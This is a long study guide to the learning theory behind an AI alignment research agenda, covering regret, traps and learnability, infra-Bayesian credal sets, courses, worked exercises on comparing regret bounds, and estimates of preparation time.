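An agent can go left or right. In environment A, going left in the first round leads to a reward of 1 in every round forever, and going right leads to 0 forever. In environment B, the rewards are swapped. The example is based on one by Marcus Hutter, who called the two outcomes heaven and hell.

To compare different discount factors, Gelb normalizes the total reward to

$$R_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t,$$

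where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. An agent that earns 1 in every round then has a total of exactly 1 for any $\gamma$.

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent goes left in the first round. Its expected total reward is $q$ in environment A and $1-q$ in environment B. The best policy for each environment earns 1, so the agent's regret is $1-q$ in A and $q$ in B. These add up to 1, so every policy has a regret of at least 1/2 in one of the two environments. The agent has no information before its first move, and what it learns afterwards doesn't help.

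Now suppose the agent can choose again in every round, and only the current choice determines the reward. It can go left first and switch if it gets nothing. Its regret is 0 in A and $1-\gamma$ in B, which is 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.999$. The regret in B shrinks as $\gamma$ grows because a single test matters less when the future has more weight.

This is the idea behind the definition of learnability. A class of environments is learnable if there is a policy $\pi_\gamma$ for each discount factor such that

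$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathrm{Reg}(\pi_\gamma, \mu, \gamma) = 0$$

for every environment $\mu$ in the class. Gelb calls this "non-anytime" learnability because the policy may depend on $\gamma$. The class with reversible choices is learnable, and the class with permanent ones isn't.

Because the definition concerns a limit, a class can satisfy it even if a single mistake causes a large loss. Suppose the wrong first move leads to 1,000 rounds without reward, after which the agent can choose again. This mistake gives a regret of $1-\gamma^{1000}$, which is 0.99996 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and still 0.095 for $\gamma = 0.9999$. The class is learnable because the regret goes to zero as $\gamma \to 1$, but an agent with an effective horizon of 100 rounds ($\gamma = 0.99$) loses almost as much as it would in a trap.

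The difficulty also depends on the whole class of environments, not on any single one. A class that contains only environment A is learnable because the agent can go left, but adding B makes the class unlearnable.

### How the standard theory avoids traps

Bandit problems by definition have no traps, meaning mistakes the agent can't recover from, and every class of bandits is learnable. Episodic theorems avoid traps by resetting the environment after each episode. Theorems about a single long interaction usually assume that the agent can always recover, for example because the diameter is finite.

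The essay *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* uses a version of the communicating condition for environments with hidden states. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only an observation that depends on the state. The POMDP is communicating if, from any state, the agent has a policy that eventually reaches any other state with probability 1. Every class of communicating POMDPs with finitely many states is learnable. The condition is stricter than necessary, because it excludes the class that contains only environment A, which is also learnable.

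Bayesian theory does provide a rule for choosing an action when the class contains a trap. If the prior gives A probability 0.4 and B probability 0.6, the Bayes-optimal policy goes right. Its regret is 1 in A and 0 in B, for an average of 0.4. This may be a sensible gamble, but the agent hasn't learned anything before making it.

Gelb proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every environment a positive probability, then Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. The main step is that an environment's prior probability times its regret can't exceed the average regret under the prior, because regret is never negative. If the average is 0.001 and an environment has a prior probability of 0.01, its regret is at most 0.1. Because the class is learnable, the average goes to zero, and so does the regret in each environment.

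Infra-Bayesianism doesn't solve the problem of traps, because every ordinary environment is also one of its hypotheses. The performance essay calls the treatment of traps a big open question for both theories and says the real world is full of them, the most notable being death. The usual regret theorems therefore don't show that an agent will explore safely. Showing that requires an addition, such as the mentor in the work by Plaut and colleagues, who could tell the agent which way to go.

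Readers need the definition of a trap even to follow the agenda, because that definition determines which theorems apply. The section "Traps and Learnability" in Gelb's introduction is the shortest adequate source.

### Why an optimal policy exists

Regret compares the agent with the best policy, but among infinitely many policies there may be no best one. Suppose an agent may press a button once, and pressing it in round $t$ pays 1 with probability $1-1/t$. Without discounting, pressing one round later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, rounds 10 and 11 tie as the best times to press.

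Gelb proves that with finitely many actions and observations, and a discount factor below 1, every environment has an optimal policy. The proof shows that the space of policies is compact and that expected reward depends continuously on the policy, then uses the fact that a continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum.

The space of policies is compact. A policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to each finite history. With three actions, each distribution is a point in a triangle that includes its edges, which is a compact space. The space of policies is an infinite product of these triangles, one for each history, so it is compact by Tychonoff's theorem, which holds for any product of compact spaces. Convergence in this space means that the action probabilities converge for every history.

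Readers don't need Tychonoff's theorem here, because there are only countably many histories and they can be numbered. Any sequence of policies has a subsequence whose probabilities converge for history 1. That subsequence has a further subsequence whose probabilities also converge for history 2, and so on. Taking the first policy from the first subsequence, a later one from the second, and so on gives a subsequence whose probabilities converge for every history.

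**Continuity.** The first $N$ rounds have finitely many possible histories, and the probability of each is a product of the agent's and the environment's probabilities. For instance, if the agent pulls lever 1 first with probability 0.5, and the lever fails to pay with probability 0.1, the history "lever 1, no payoff" has probability 0.05. The expected reward over these rounds is a finite sum of such products times rewards, so a small change in the policy's probabilities changes the expected reward only slightly.

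The remaining rounds have to be negligible. Gelb uses the dominated convergence theorem, which allows a limit and an expectation to be swapped if a single function with finite expectation bounds all the functions involved. Here the bound is 1, the largest possible total. The discount factor gives a more direct argument. After $N$ rounds the remaining weight is $\gamma^N$ under any policy. For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $N = 1{,}000$, this is about 0.00004.

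The proof combines these facts with what Gelb calls the "epsilon over three" trick. Suppose a sequence of policies converges to a policy $\pi$. To show that their rewards come within $\varepsilon$ of the reward of $\pi$, we choose $N$ so large that ignoring later rounds changes each policy's total reward by less than $\varepsilon/3$. Far enough along the sequence, the total rewards from the first $N$ rounds also differ from that of $\pi$ by less than $\varepsilon/3$. The three errors add up to less than $\varepsilon$.

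In the button example without discounting, continuity fails. As $t$ grows, the policies "press in round $t$" converge to "never press", because for any fixed history, every policy with large enough $t$ waits. The expected rewards of these policies approach 1, but "never press" earns 0.

The optimal policy can also be deterministic. A randomized policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, so its reward is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best of them. Gelb's proof of this step treats the deterministic policies as countable, but with two or more actions they are uncountable. The result still holds because there are only finitely many deterministic policies over the first $N$ rounds, and the later rounds are again negligible.

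### What Kreyszig and Durrett cover

Kosoy's reading list recommends chapters 1 to 4 of Kreyszig's *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* and chapters 4 to 6 of Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*. These chapters don't match the proof above very well. Kreyszig explains metric spaces in chapter 1 and compactness in chapter 2, including why a continuous function attains its maximum on a compact set, but doesn't prove Tychonoff's theorem. Munkres's *Topology* is the standard reference for that theorem. Durrett covers dominated convergence in chapter 1, which isn't on the list. Chapters 4 to 6 of the fifth edition cover martingales, Markov chains and ergodic theorems.

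The recommended chapters are more useful for other proofs. Kosoy's thesis relies on dual spaces, which Kreyszig covers in chapter 2. Chapter 4 covers weak convergence, which helps with sets of distributions over infinite histories. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality applies to martingales.

Readers who only want to follow the papers can take the existence of an optimal policy for granted. To check the classical proof, they need only a first course in analysis if they use the two shortcuts, and Gelb's introduction with its proof section is enough. Measure theory becomes hard to avoid when proofs refer to whole infinite histories. If lever 1 pays out with probability 0.9 on each pull, every infinite string of payoffs has probability zero, so one can't calculate expectations by adding up the probabilities of single strings.

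The comments on Gelb's post are also worth reading. One commenter points out that the distance between distributions comes from half the sum of absolute differences, not the Euclidean norm as stated. The compactness proof still works because both distances have the same convergent sequences. Another commenter notes that the loss depends only on what the agent does and observes, whereas most people still care about their children when blindfolded. This restriction matters for alignment because such an agent cares only about what it observes.

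### A worst-case expectation

An urn contains 100 balls, of which 30 are red. The other 70 are black or yellow, and at most 50 are black. If $b$ is the probability of drawing a black ball, the probability of yellow is $0.7-b$. If we allow mixtures of possible urns, $b$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The resulting distributions form a credal set, which is a line segment from (0.3, 0, 0.7) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), where the coordinates are the probabilities of red, black and yellow.

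A ticket pays 1 for yellow, 0.5 for red and nothing for black. Its expected value is $0.15 + 0.7 - b = 0.85 - b$, so its worst-case expected value is 0.35, at $b = 0.5$. A second ticket pays 1 for black, 0.5 for red and nothing for yellow. Its expected value is $0.15 + b$, so its worst-case expected value is 0.15, at $b = 0$.

Someone who holds both tickets always receives exactly 1, but the two worst-case expectations add up to only 0.5 because no single urn is the worst for both tickets. Ordinary expectations always add up, and classical regret proofs use this constantly, for example to split regret into a contribution from each arm. With credal sets, the worst-case expectation of a sum is at least the sum of the worst-case expectations and can be larger, so this step needs checking in a proof.

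The worst case over a line segment is at an endpoint, and over a polygon at a corner, so adding mixtures to a set never changes its worst case. If the urn had either no black balls or exactly 50, the tickets would have the same guarantees as before. Considering only convex sets therefore loses no generality.

### From the worst case to learnability

Part three of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* repeats the classical definitions with credal sets in place of distributions. An ordinary environment and a policy determine a distribution over infinite histories. In infra-Bayesianism, the hypothesis is a crisp causal law $\Lambda$, which is built from a set of environments. For each policy $\pi$, $\Lambda(\pi)$ is the smallest credal set that contains every distribution these environments produce with $\pi$.

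The value of a policy is its worst-case expected reward over this set, so its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, \Lambda, \gamma) = \max_{\pi'}\min_{\nu\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_\gamma] \;-\; \min_{\nu\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb{E}_\nu[R_\gamma].$$

A class of laws is learnable if some family of policies makes this regret go to zero for every law in the class as $\gamma\to 1$. If each law contains a single environment, this is the classical definition. The theorem about Bayes-optimal policies also holds in this setting.

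In the trap example, learnability depends on how the hypotheses are chosen. If A and B are two separate laws, the class is still unlearnable. If they are merged into one law, "either A or B", the class becomes learnable. The worst-case reward is then 0 whichever way the agent goes, so every policy has zero regret. If the law also guarantees the agent a fair coin, tossing it ensures an expected reward of 1/2, and an agent that does this has zero regret. The coin has to be part of the law because the sequence uses deterministic policies and treats random number generators as part of the environment, which might tamper with them. The merged class is learnable only because the benchmark has fallen from 1 to 0, or to 1/2 with the coin, so learnability is of little use unless the laws also guarantee something useful.

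### What a partial law can guarantee

The performance essay gives an example in which a partial law does help. The agent sees one bit per round, which is 1 exactly when the round number is square-free (not divisible by any perfect square above 1). The agent's actions don't affect the bits. Seeing a 1 gives the agent a loss of 2, and one of its two actions adds a further loss of 1 and never has any benefit.

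A classical agent can have vanishing regret in every communicating POMDP with finitely many states and still take the bad action whenever the bits follow the square-free pattern. In any such POMDP, the pattern has at most a tiny probability of continuing for long, so taking the bad action barely affects the agent's regret there. But in an environment that always produces square-free bits, the agent takes the bad action forever.

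The class can also include the law that the bit is 0 in every round divisible by 4 or 9, with no restriction on the other two-thirds of rounds. Under this law, an agent that never takes the bad action loses at most 2 × 0.667 = 1.33 per round on average. The square-free sequence satisfies the law, and about 60.8% of its bits are 1, which adds 1.22 to the average loss per round. An agent that also took the bad action every time would lose 2.22, much more than the 1.33 it could have guaranteed. An agent with vanishing regret can therefore take the bad action in at most about 12% of rounds, the difference between 1.33 and 1.22. If the class also contains a law that extends the restriction to multiples of 25, the limit falls to about 6%.

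The same calculation shows why the guarantee is weak. The agent may waste the 12% because the world is slightly more favorable than the law requires. If the world is much more favorable than every law the agent knows, a regret bound allows the agent to waste a lot, for instance by repeatedly touching a stove it has already learned is hot. The essay concludes that the general guarantees proved so far are "pretty weak" but still an improvement on the classical theory. That seems a fair reading of the example, since the guarantee gets weaker as the law fits the world less closely.

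Readers need to understand worst-case expectations and laws to follow any of the infra-Bayesian papers, and part three of the sequence is the shortest adequate source. Readers who want to check the proofs also need its proof section, which shows that the worst-case reward depends continuously on the policy. Part four is useful preparation for Appel and Kosoy's application to MDPs because it covers planning when credal sets govern the transitions. Part five can wait unless a reader is interested in Newcomb's problem, since it goes beyond credal sets to treat several problems of that kind.

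### Universal priors and computation

A universal prior is meant to avoid the choice of a narrow hypothesis class. Solomonoff's version covers every computable sequence and gives shorter programs more weight, much like the description lengths in chapter 7 of the learning-theory text. It can learn some partial regularities without a special law for them. The performance essay cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that if a sequence's even-numbered bits are all the same, the predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1, whatever the odd-numbered bits are, even if they are uncomputable. The 2011 paper left open what happens if the even bits are random with a fixed bias.

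Unlike a predictor, an agent can trigger a trap. The class of all computable environments contains both A and B, so it isn't learnable. If the program for A is ten bits shorter than the one for B, the prior makes A about 1,000 times as likely as B, and the agent goes left. In another programming language, the program for B might be shorter. The choice of language usually stops mattering to a predictor once it has enough data, but an agent whose first move is irreversible has to make that move without any data.

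Solomonoff's prior is impossible to compute exactly. Even for simpler priors, finding the Bayes-optimal policy is usually infeasible, which is one reason researchers prove regret bounds for practical algorithms such as UCB.

Readers need universal priors to follow the wider agenda, but not for the regret papers, however closely they read them. Hutter's 2000 paper *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* is a shorter alternative to his book, and the list includes Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* as a bonus. Chapter 8 of the learning-theory text is enough to follow the discussion of computational limits, but extending the theory to agents with limited computing power requires a proper course in computational complexity.

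The table covers the list's mathematics and complexity entries, with shorter routes for readers who need only the regret papers.

| Entry | Chapters on the list | Use | Level | Shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreyszig, functional analysis | 1–4 | Dual spaces and convergence of distributions | Checking | Chapters 1, 2 and 4 |
| Durrett, probability | 4–6 | Data that depend on earlier data | Checking | Bandit text, ch. 3 |
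| Cover and Thomas, information theory | 2 | Relative entropy in lower bounds | Checking | Bandit text, ch. 14 |
| Karlin and Peres, game theory | No particular chapters | Guaranteed values of games | Checking | Slivkins's chapter on repeated games |
| Goldreich, computational complexity | 1, 2, 5, 10 | Whether an agent is feasible to compute | Extending | Learning-theory text, ch. 8, for a first look |
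| Hindley, lambda calculus; Comon and colleagues, tree automata; Mac Lane, category theory | Comon 1; Mac Lane I, III, IV, VI | Other parts of the agenda | Extending | Postpone |

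## Courses, exercises and tests of understanding

Readers who work through these chapters alone have nobody to point out a step they have misunderstood. Recorded lectures help a little, and problem sets with solutions help more. The problems later in this section let readers check whether they can use what they have read.

### Courses for readers working alone

The closest match to the alignment papers is a lecture series on statistical learning theory that Kosoy posted in October 2025 for people who want to work on her research agenda. Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint organized it. The lecture notes and homework are online, and the recordings include discussions of the homework. The series seems to come from a six-week course; Gergely and Kōshin invited applications for it in *Announcement* in early 2025. The course topics were MDPs with and without hidden states, learnability, sample complexity,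 bandits, VC dimension and PAC learning, but not credal sets.

That course required a university mathematics major's skill at proofs but little specific knowledge. Applicants had to answer two entry questions, one fairly easy and one hard, which readers can still use to check quickly whether the level is right for them. When a commenter with only school mathematics asked what to read first, someone suggested Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and Sipser's *Introduction to the Theory of Computation*.

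Kosoy's recorded lectures cover her learning-theoretic agenda. She gave them to the winter 2024 cohort of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, and meant them to complement her *learning theoretic agenda reading list*. The sound is poor. The lectures leave out two advanced parts of the agenda and have no homework, so they are better for seeing how the agenda uses the mathematics than for learning the mathematics.

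Krishnamurthy's course at Columbia University is the best choice for practice with proofs. It has two homework assignments on proofs and algorithm design, both with solutions online, and notes for many of the lectures. The syllabus assigns chapters from the learning-theory text, the bandit text and the RL monograph, and progresses from bandits to MDPs with too many states to count. Readers preparing for the alignment papers can skip the two lectures on policy gradients and the one on imitation learning. The syllabus doesn't list the DEC as a topic.

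Rakhlin's MIT course 9.522, *Statistical Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making* (2023), has 27 lectures in nearly the same order as the decision-making notes. Nine of them deal with the decision-estimation coefficient (DEC), including two on the lower bound alone, so that chapter of the notes is likely to be slow reading. The course website lists no recordings or problem sets, but several chapters of the notes end with exercises, including those on multi-armed bandits and contextual bandits.

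Yang's notes for a Yale course, *S&DS 685 — Reinforcement Learning and Sequential Decision Making*, have interactive graphs and worked examples. The first six of the eleven chapters cover MDPs, planning and exploration, including UCB-VI. The rest cover applications such as training language models on human preferences. The notes are a gentle introduction to the Bellman equations for readers who also want to know how current systems use them, but only chapter 6 is about regret.

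Readers who want only the ideas of infra-Bayesianism can watch a 2022 introductory video series, made with Appel as mentor. The first four videos cover the background, and Kosoy checked parts 5 to 8 for accuracy. One video presents an alignment proposal that was changing quickly at the time, and the makers warned that parts of it would soon be out of date. They also wrote a much more technical problem set and recommend watching the videos first, since the videos don't give away the answers.

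| Course | Coverage | Recordings | Notes | Problem sets | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szucs and Flint | Learning theory, bandits, MDPs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Recorded discussions |
| Kosoy, MATS lectures | The learning-theoretic agenda | Yes, with poor sound | None listed | None listed | None listed |
| Rakhlin, MIT | Bandits, MDPs, the DEC | None listed | The decision-making notes | Exercises in the notes | None listed |
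| Krishnamurthy, Columbia | Learning theory, bandits, MDPs | None listed | Yes | Two | Yes |
| Yang, Yale | MDPs, exploration, applications | None listed | Yes | None listed | None listed |
| Infra-Bayesianism videos | Main ideas and motivation | Yes | None listed | One, separate | None listed |

Two other university courses include assignments that a reader can try at home. In *CSC 696H* (2024), at the University of Arizona, every registered student presents a theory paper to the class. The recordings are on the university's course system, but the public website links to six similar courses elsewhere. The main assignment in the University of Illinois' *CS 542 Statistical Reinforcement Learning (F25)* (2025) is a project that involves reproducing theoretical analyses from existing papers. Writing out every step of a published proof is good preparation for checking other proofs.

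### Repairing the UCB proof

This problem, for readers who want to check proofs, is to write out a version of the bandit text's UCB proof under a weaker assumption. The original proof assumes that each arm has one fixed distribution of rewards. In a footnote to her thesis, Kosoy remarks that only each arm's expected reward must stay fixed, while the shape of its distribution may depend on everything that has happened so far. She says the proof then needs only the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality in place of Hoeffding's, though the coefficients get worse, but she doesn't write out the new proof.

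For example, take a lever with an expected payoff of 0.5. If another lever has just paid, this one gives exactly 0.5. Otherwise it gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected payoff never changes, but the spread depends on the past. (If the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1, the expected payoff determines the whole distribution, so there is nothing to repair.)

Much of the proof still works. Regret is still the sum of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls, because each pull adds the arm's gap to the regret on average, whatever happened before. The argument that limits the pulls of a bad arm also applies, since it requires only that the confidence intervals hold.

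We can no longer draw the stack of payoffs in advance, because one lever's fifth payoff may now depend on what another lever gave just before. We need to replace this step with one that follows the payoffs as they occur.

For arm $i$, let $D_s$ be the reward from the $s$-th pull minus the expected reward $\mu_i$. If the agent never pulls the arm $s$ times, let $D_s = 0$. Just before the $s$-th pull, the expected value of $D_s$ given the whole past is zero, which is what Azuma–Hoeffding requires in place of independence. With rewards between −1 and 1, $D_s$ always lies between $-1-\mu_i$ and $1-\mu_i$, an interval of length 2. The inequality then gives

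$$P\big(|D_1 + \dots + D_s| \geq x\big) \;\leq\; 2e^{-x^2/(2s)}.$$

With this form of the inequality, the right side is $2/N^2$ for $x = 2\sqrt{s \ln N}$, as in the original proof. The rest of the proof is then unchanged, so the regret bound keeps the same coefficients and is still 2,665 for ten arms, 10,000 rounds and a gap of 0.5.

Kosoy may have had in mind a cruder form of Azuma–Hoeffding, which many books state for steps of absolute size at most $c$, with the probability bound $2e^{-x^2/(2sc^2)}$. Here $D_s$ can be as large as 2 in absolute value, so $c = 2$ and the agent has to double its bonus. This raises the limit on pulls of each bad arm from 590 to 2,358. The bound is then vacuous, because it allows nine bad arms to take 21,222 pulls in total and there are only 10,000 rounds.

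A more serious mistake is to apply the inequality round by round instead of pull by pull. The reader sums the deviations of arm $i$ over all 10,000 rounds, counting zero when the agent pulled another arm. The sum is valid, but the basic form of the inequality then allows a total deviation of $2\sqrt{N\ln N} \approx 607$, however rarely the agent pulled arm $i$. After 100 pulls, the average could be off by 6.07, which is uninformative because the average must lie between −1 and 1 anyway. A reader who gets this result should go back to the definition of $D_s$.

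The repair fails if the expected reward itself can change, because the expected value of $D_s$ is then no longer zero. That case requires an adversarial algorithm such as Exp3, or Kosoy's credal sets.

### Comparing two regret bounds

This problem needs only arithmetic and careful reading. A Markov game is an MDP in which an opponent also acts. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, studied an agent that sees the state and its own reward but never the opponent's action. Without constants and logarithms, their regret bound over $T$ episodes is

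$$H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode, $S$ the number of states at each step and $A$ the number of the agent's actions. Appel and Kosoy present their bound for robust MDPs, $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, as an improvement for large $T$. The question is how large $T$ has to be for $H = 10$, $S = 20$ and $A = 4$.

Inserting the numbers gives $431\,T^{2/3}$ for the old bound and $1{,}789\sqrt{T}$ for the new one, which is smaller once $T$ exceeds 5,120. If the agent can lose at most 10 per episode, the new bound becomes informative after 32,000 episodes and the old one after 80,000. The new bound therefore seems tighter at every horizon where either is informative.

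That answer is wrong because the two bounds use different reward scales. Tian and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total for an episode can reach 10. Appel and Kosoy assume that their robust MDPs are "1-bounded", meaning roughly that nature can always hold the expected total for an episode to at most 1. The agent's benchmark is then at most 1 per episode, and so is its regret.

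If an episode's total reward can be as high as 10, the theorem applies after dividing every reward by 10, and the resulting regret bound must then be multiplied by 10. This gives a new bound of $17{,}889\sqrt{T}$, which is vacuous for the first 3.2 million episodes and falls below the old bound only after 5.12 billion.

In other problems, such as a game that the agent wins or loses at the end, the total reward in an episode is at most 1, and both formulas apply as printed.

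| Largest payoff per episode | New bound informative after | Old bound informative after | New bound smaller after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 million episodes | 80,000 | 5.12 billion |
| 1 | 3.2 million | 80 million | 5,120 |
| Scales mixed up | 32,000 | 80,000 | 5,120 |

The second row unfairly favors the new bound, because Appel and Kosoy themselves attribute one factor of $H$ in the old bound to the missing assumption of 1-boundedness. If adding that assumption to the old proof removes that factor, the old bound falls to $43\,T^{2/3}$. It is then informative after 80,000 episodes, and the new bound overtakes it after 5.12 billion, as in the first row.

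On equal scales, the crossing point is $S^7A$ episodes, so the number of states matters far more than the number of actions. With five states instead of 20, the crossing point is 312,500 episodes. The better exponent is a theoretical advance, but for 20 states it has no practical value until an agent has played billions of episodes. The omitted constants could change all these figures substantially.

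Readers can also do a check without a calculator. Tian and colleagues state the old bound in this form only for $T \geq H^3SA$, which is 80,000 here. The bound falls below $HT$, the largest possible regret, at exactly this threshold.

### Naming the benchmark of an unfamiliar theorem

The last problem tests whether a reader can follow a new paper. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, return to the setting of Tian and colleagues. They prove that, with high probability, the "empirical Nash-value regret" of their algorithm over $T$ episodes is at most

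$$\tilde O\big(H^{3/2}\, S\sqrt{AT}\big).$$

What is the benchmark, what does the theorem assume, and when does the bound say something?

The benchmark comes from *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (2026). It is the best expected result that an agent could guarantee if the opponent were limited in each state to the strategies it actually used there over the $T$ episodes, but could pick the worst of them for the agent separately in each state.

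A one-step game shows how this differs from other benchmarks. The agent and the opponent each choose heads or tails at the same time, and the agent earns 1 if the choices match. The opponent plays heads with probability 0.7 in 50 of the 100 episodes and 0.6 in the other 50. An agent that tosses a fair coin earns 50 on average over the 100 episodes.

| Benchmark | Expected total | Regret of the coin-tossing agent |
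|---|---|---|
| Best fixed policy in hindsight (always heads) | 65 | 15 |
| Empirical Nash value | 60 | 10 |
| Minimax value of the game | 50 | 0 |
| Guarantee if the opponent sees the agent's choice first | 0 | −50 |

The second figure is 60 because an agent that always plays heads wins at least 60% of the time against either strategy the opponent used. If the opponent had used only one strategy, the first two benchmarks would be equal. Tian and colleagues use the third benchmark.

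The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and fixed rules under which the next state depends only on the current state and both players' actions. The agent knows the number of episodes in advance and sees the state and its own loss, which is at most 1 per step. The opponent may know the algorithm and even the agent's policy for the coming episode, but it must choose its own policy before the episode starts, without knowing how the agent's random choices will turn out.

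The answer to the last question depends on what $S$ means. Liu and colleagues count the states at all steps together, so a game with ten steps and 20 states per step has $S = 200$. Without constants and logarithms, the bound is $12{,}649\sqrt{T}$ and stops being vacuous after 1.6 million episodes. A reader who uses $S = 20$, as in the previous problem, gets 16,000 episodes, which is too low by a factor of 100. With $S = 200$, the new bound falls below that of Tian and colleagues after 640 million episodes.

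A careful reader will also notice that no computer could run the theorem's algorithm on this game. The algorithm keeps a weight for every table of predicted losses on a fine grid, and for 1.6 million episodes there are more than $10^{1200}$ such tables. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve the same rate. They also disclose that OpenAI's GPT-6 materially influenced the proofs.

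Readers who want to go further can work out why the rate of $T^{2/3}$ was hard to beat. Earlier algorithms estimate the loss in later states from past visits. Suppose that, over a million episodes, the loss in a later state is 0 until the last 10,000 episodes and 1 in each of those. The running average of the loss never rises above 0.01. The estimates used at the earlier step therefore add up to at most 100 over those last episodes, while the agent loses 10,000, which is $T^{2/3}$. Giving old data less weight would help here, but it makes the estimates noisier.

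The coin game also settles a disagreement about the previous problem. Appel and Kosoy describe the setting of Tian and colleagues as a special case of their own. Liu and colleagues object that the opponent in Appel and Kosoy's setting can respond to the agent's latest move, so Appel and Kosoy's benchmark is weaker and their guarantee doesn't carry over. The coin game supports this objection. As a robust MDP, it allows either outcome after heads and either after tails, so the best guarantee is 0 and no agent can have positive regret. A bound on that regret doesn't show whether the agent achieves the 50 it could secure by tossing a coin. Comparing the two formulas is therefore fair only in games where the opponent gains nothing by moving second.

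### How preparation goes wrong

A reader who has only read the UCB proof may recognize every line and still be unable to repair it. Typically, their answer replaces the name of one inequality with the other but leaves the stack of payoffs in place. Gergely and Kōshin built their course around problem sets because, in their experience, solving problems is what enables people to use the material. The people who made the infra-Bayesianism videos likewise learned the subject mainly by working through an early version of their problem set together. Both groups reached the same view, though neither tested it against other ways of studying.

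People who study alone also lack outside pressure. The course created it by charging $200, then refunding $25 for each week attended and the last $50 on completion. A weekly meeting with another reader, where each presents one solution, would do the same.

**Reading cover to cover.** A reader making this mistake finds the papers no easier to read after weeks of study. Someone who starts the bandit text on page 1 must read 18 chapters before reaching the linear bandits that Kosoy's thesis builds on. Teachers select chapters instead; Krishnamurthy's syllabus, for example, assigns four of the 38 (4, 7, 11 and 19). A reader who can't say which theorem their current chapter will help them understand should open the paper, find the first term in its main theorem that they can't define, and read about that next.

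**Confusing two notions of regret** is the hardest failure to notice, because the calculations can all be correct. A reader might quote the $T^{2/3}$ bound of Tian and colleagues as a guarantee against the best policy in hindsight, but it bounds regret against the minimax value. They also prove that sublinear regret against the best policy in hindsight is out of reach for any realistic number of episodes. In their example, the agent has to enter a secret combination of $H$ bits, one per step. The opponent scrambles the states at random, so the agent learns only at the end whether the whole combination was right. With 30 steps there are about a billion combinations, and regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes until there have been about a billion of them.

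Kosoy's thesis poses a similar risk because it uses the same symbol for regret in stochastic and adversarial bandits. She explains that the benchmark in the adversarial case covers only "short-term counterfactuals", meaning what another arm would have earned in each round given what nature did in that round. It does not account for how nature would have reacted later.

Suppose an agent and an opponent each choose to share or to grab. The agent earns 0.6 if both share, 0.2 if both grab, 1 if it alone grabs and 0 if it alone shares. The opponent shares in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. An agent that always grabs earns 20.8 over 100 rounds. Always sharing would have earned only 0.6 against the moves the opponent actually made, so the agent's adversarial regret is zero. But an agent that actually shared every round would have earned 60. Someone who reads "no regret"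 as "no better policy existed" will get this example wrong, and working out both totals by hand is the quickest way to find the mistake.

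## How long the preparation takes

A mathematics graduate who wants to follow the alignment papers needs roughly 60 hours of preparation, and an undergraduate who wants to extend them needs roughly 1,000. Both figures are estimates based on a count of pages and exercises, and could easily be off by a factor of two. Official course workloads provide a second estimate for readers who want to check proofs.

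### The official workload of a course

MIT's *Registration* page defines a unit of credit as about 14 hours of work per term, including class time and preparation. MIT's *Brain and Cognitive Sciences (Course 9)* catalogue lists Rakhlin's course on statistical reinforcement learning at 12 units, or about 168 hours. It gives nine hours of class and three of preparation a week, but the two numbers are probably swapped, because the MIT timetable for 2023 has only two 90-minute lectures a week. The 27 lectures take 40.5 hours, which leaves about 4.7 hours of a student's own work for each lecture.

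European universities use ECTS credits. According to the *ECTS Users' Guide* (2015), one credit usually corresponds to 25 to 30 hours of work.

- EPFL's *Principles of online decision-making* covers bandits, MDPs and regret bounds for six credits, or 150 to 180 hours. Lectures, exercise classes and labs take up 56 of them.
- ENS's *Learning Theory from First Principles* has nine three-hour sessions and counts for four credits, or 100 to 120 hours.
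- The University of Mannheim's *Reinforcement Learning* counts for ten credits, or 250 to 300 hours. Only 10 of its 26 lectures cover bandits and planning in a known MDP, and a proportional share of the workload is 96 to 115 hours.

No single course matches the reading recommended for checking the alignment papers. The closest combination is the ENS course plus the first 20 lectures of Rakhlin's course, which end with the lower bound for the decision-estimation coefficient. Those lectures take about 124 of that course's 168 hours, so the combination takes 224 to 244 hours.

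Official workloads are a weak guide to how much time students spend. MIT gives the same 12 units to Vision in Art and Neuroscience, a course in which students prepare a gallery exhibition, so the number seems to reflect the standard size of a course more than the difficulty of its proofs. The ECTS guide also warns that its hours describe a typical student and that individuals vary.

### A count of pages and exercises

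The other method adds reading time to exercise time:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{pages} \times \text{minutes per page}}{60} + 1.5 \times \text{exercises}.$$

The factor of 1.5 assumes 90 minutes per exercise, which is a guess.

The recommended reading totals 239 pages for someone who only wants to follow the papers and 363 for someone who wants to check them. The bandit text accounts for 109 and 168 of those pages, excluding exercises. The lower count assumes reading only the openings of its ten proof-heavy chapters, at about two pages each. Both counts are based on the book's table of contents, which gives the starting page of every chapter and exercise section. The counts for the other texts are rougher, and the one for Gelb's online sequence is a conversion into book pages.

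| Minutes per page | Following: 239 pages, 15 exercises | Checking: 363 pages, 50 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62 hours | 136 hours |
| 20 | 102 hours | 196 hours |
| 40 | 182 hours | 317 hours |

The course estimate of 224 to 244 hours falls between the last two figures for checking and works out to 25 to 28 minutes per page. Lattimore and Szepesvári suggest an afternoon for each chapter of the bandit text. The recommended chapters average a little over eight pages without exercises, so if an afternoon is three or four hours, that is 22 to 29 minutes per page.

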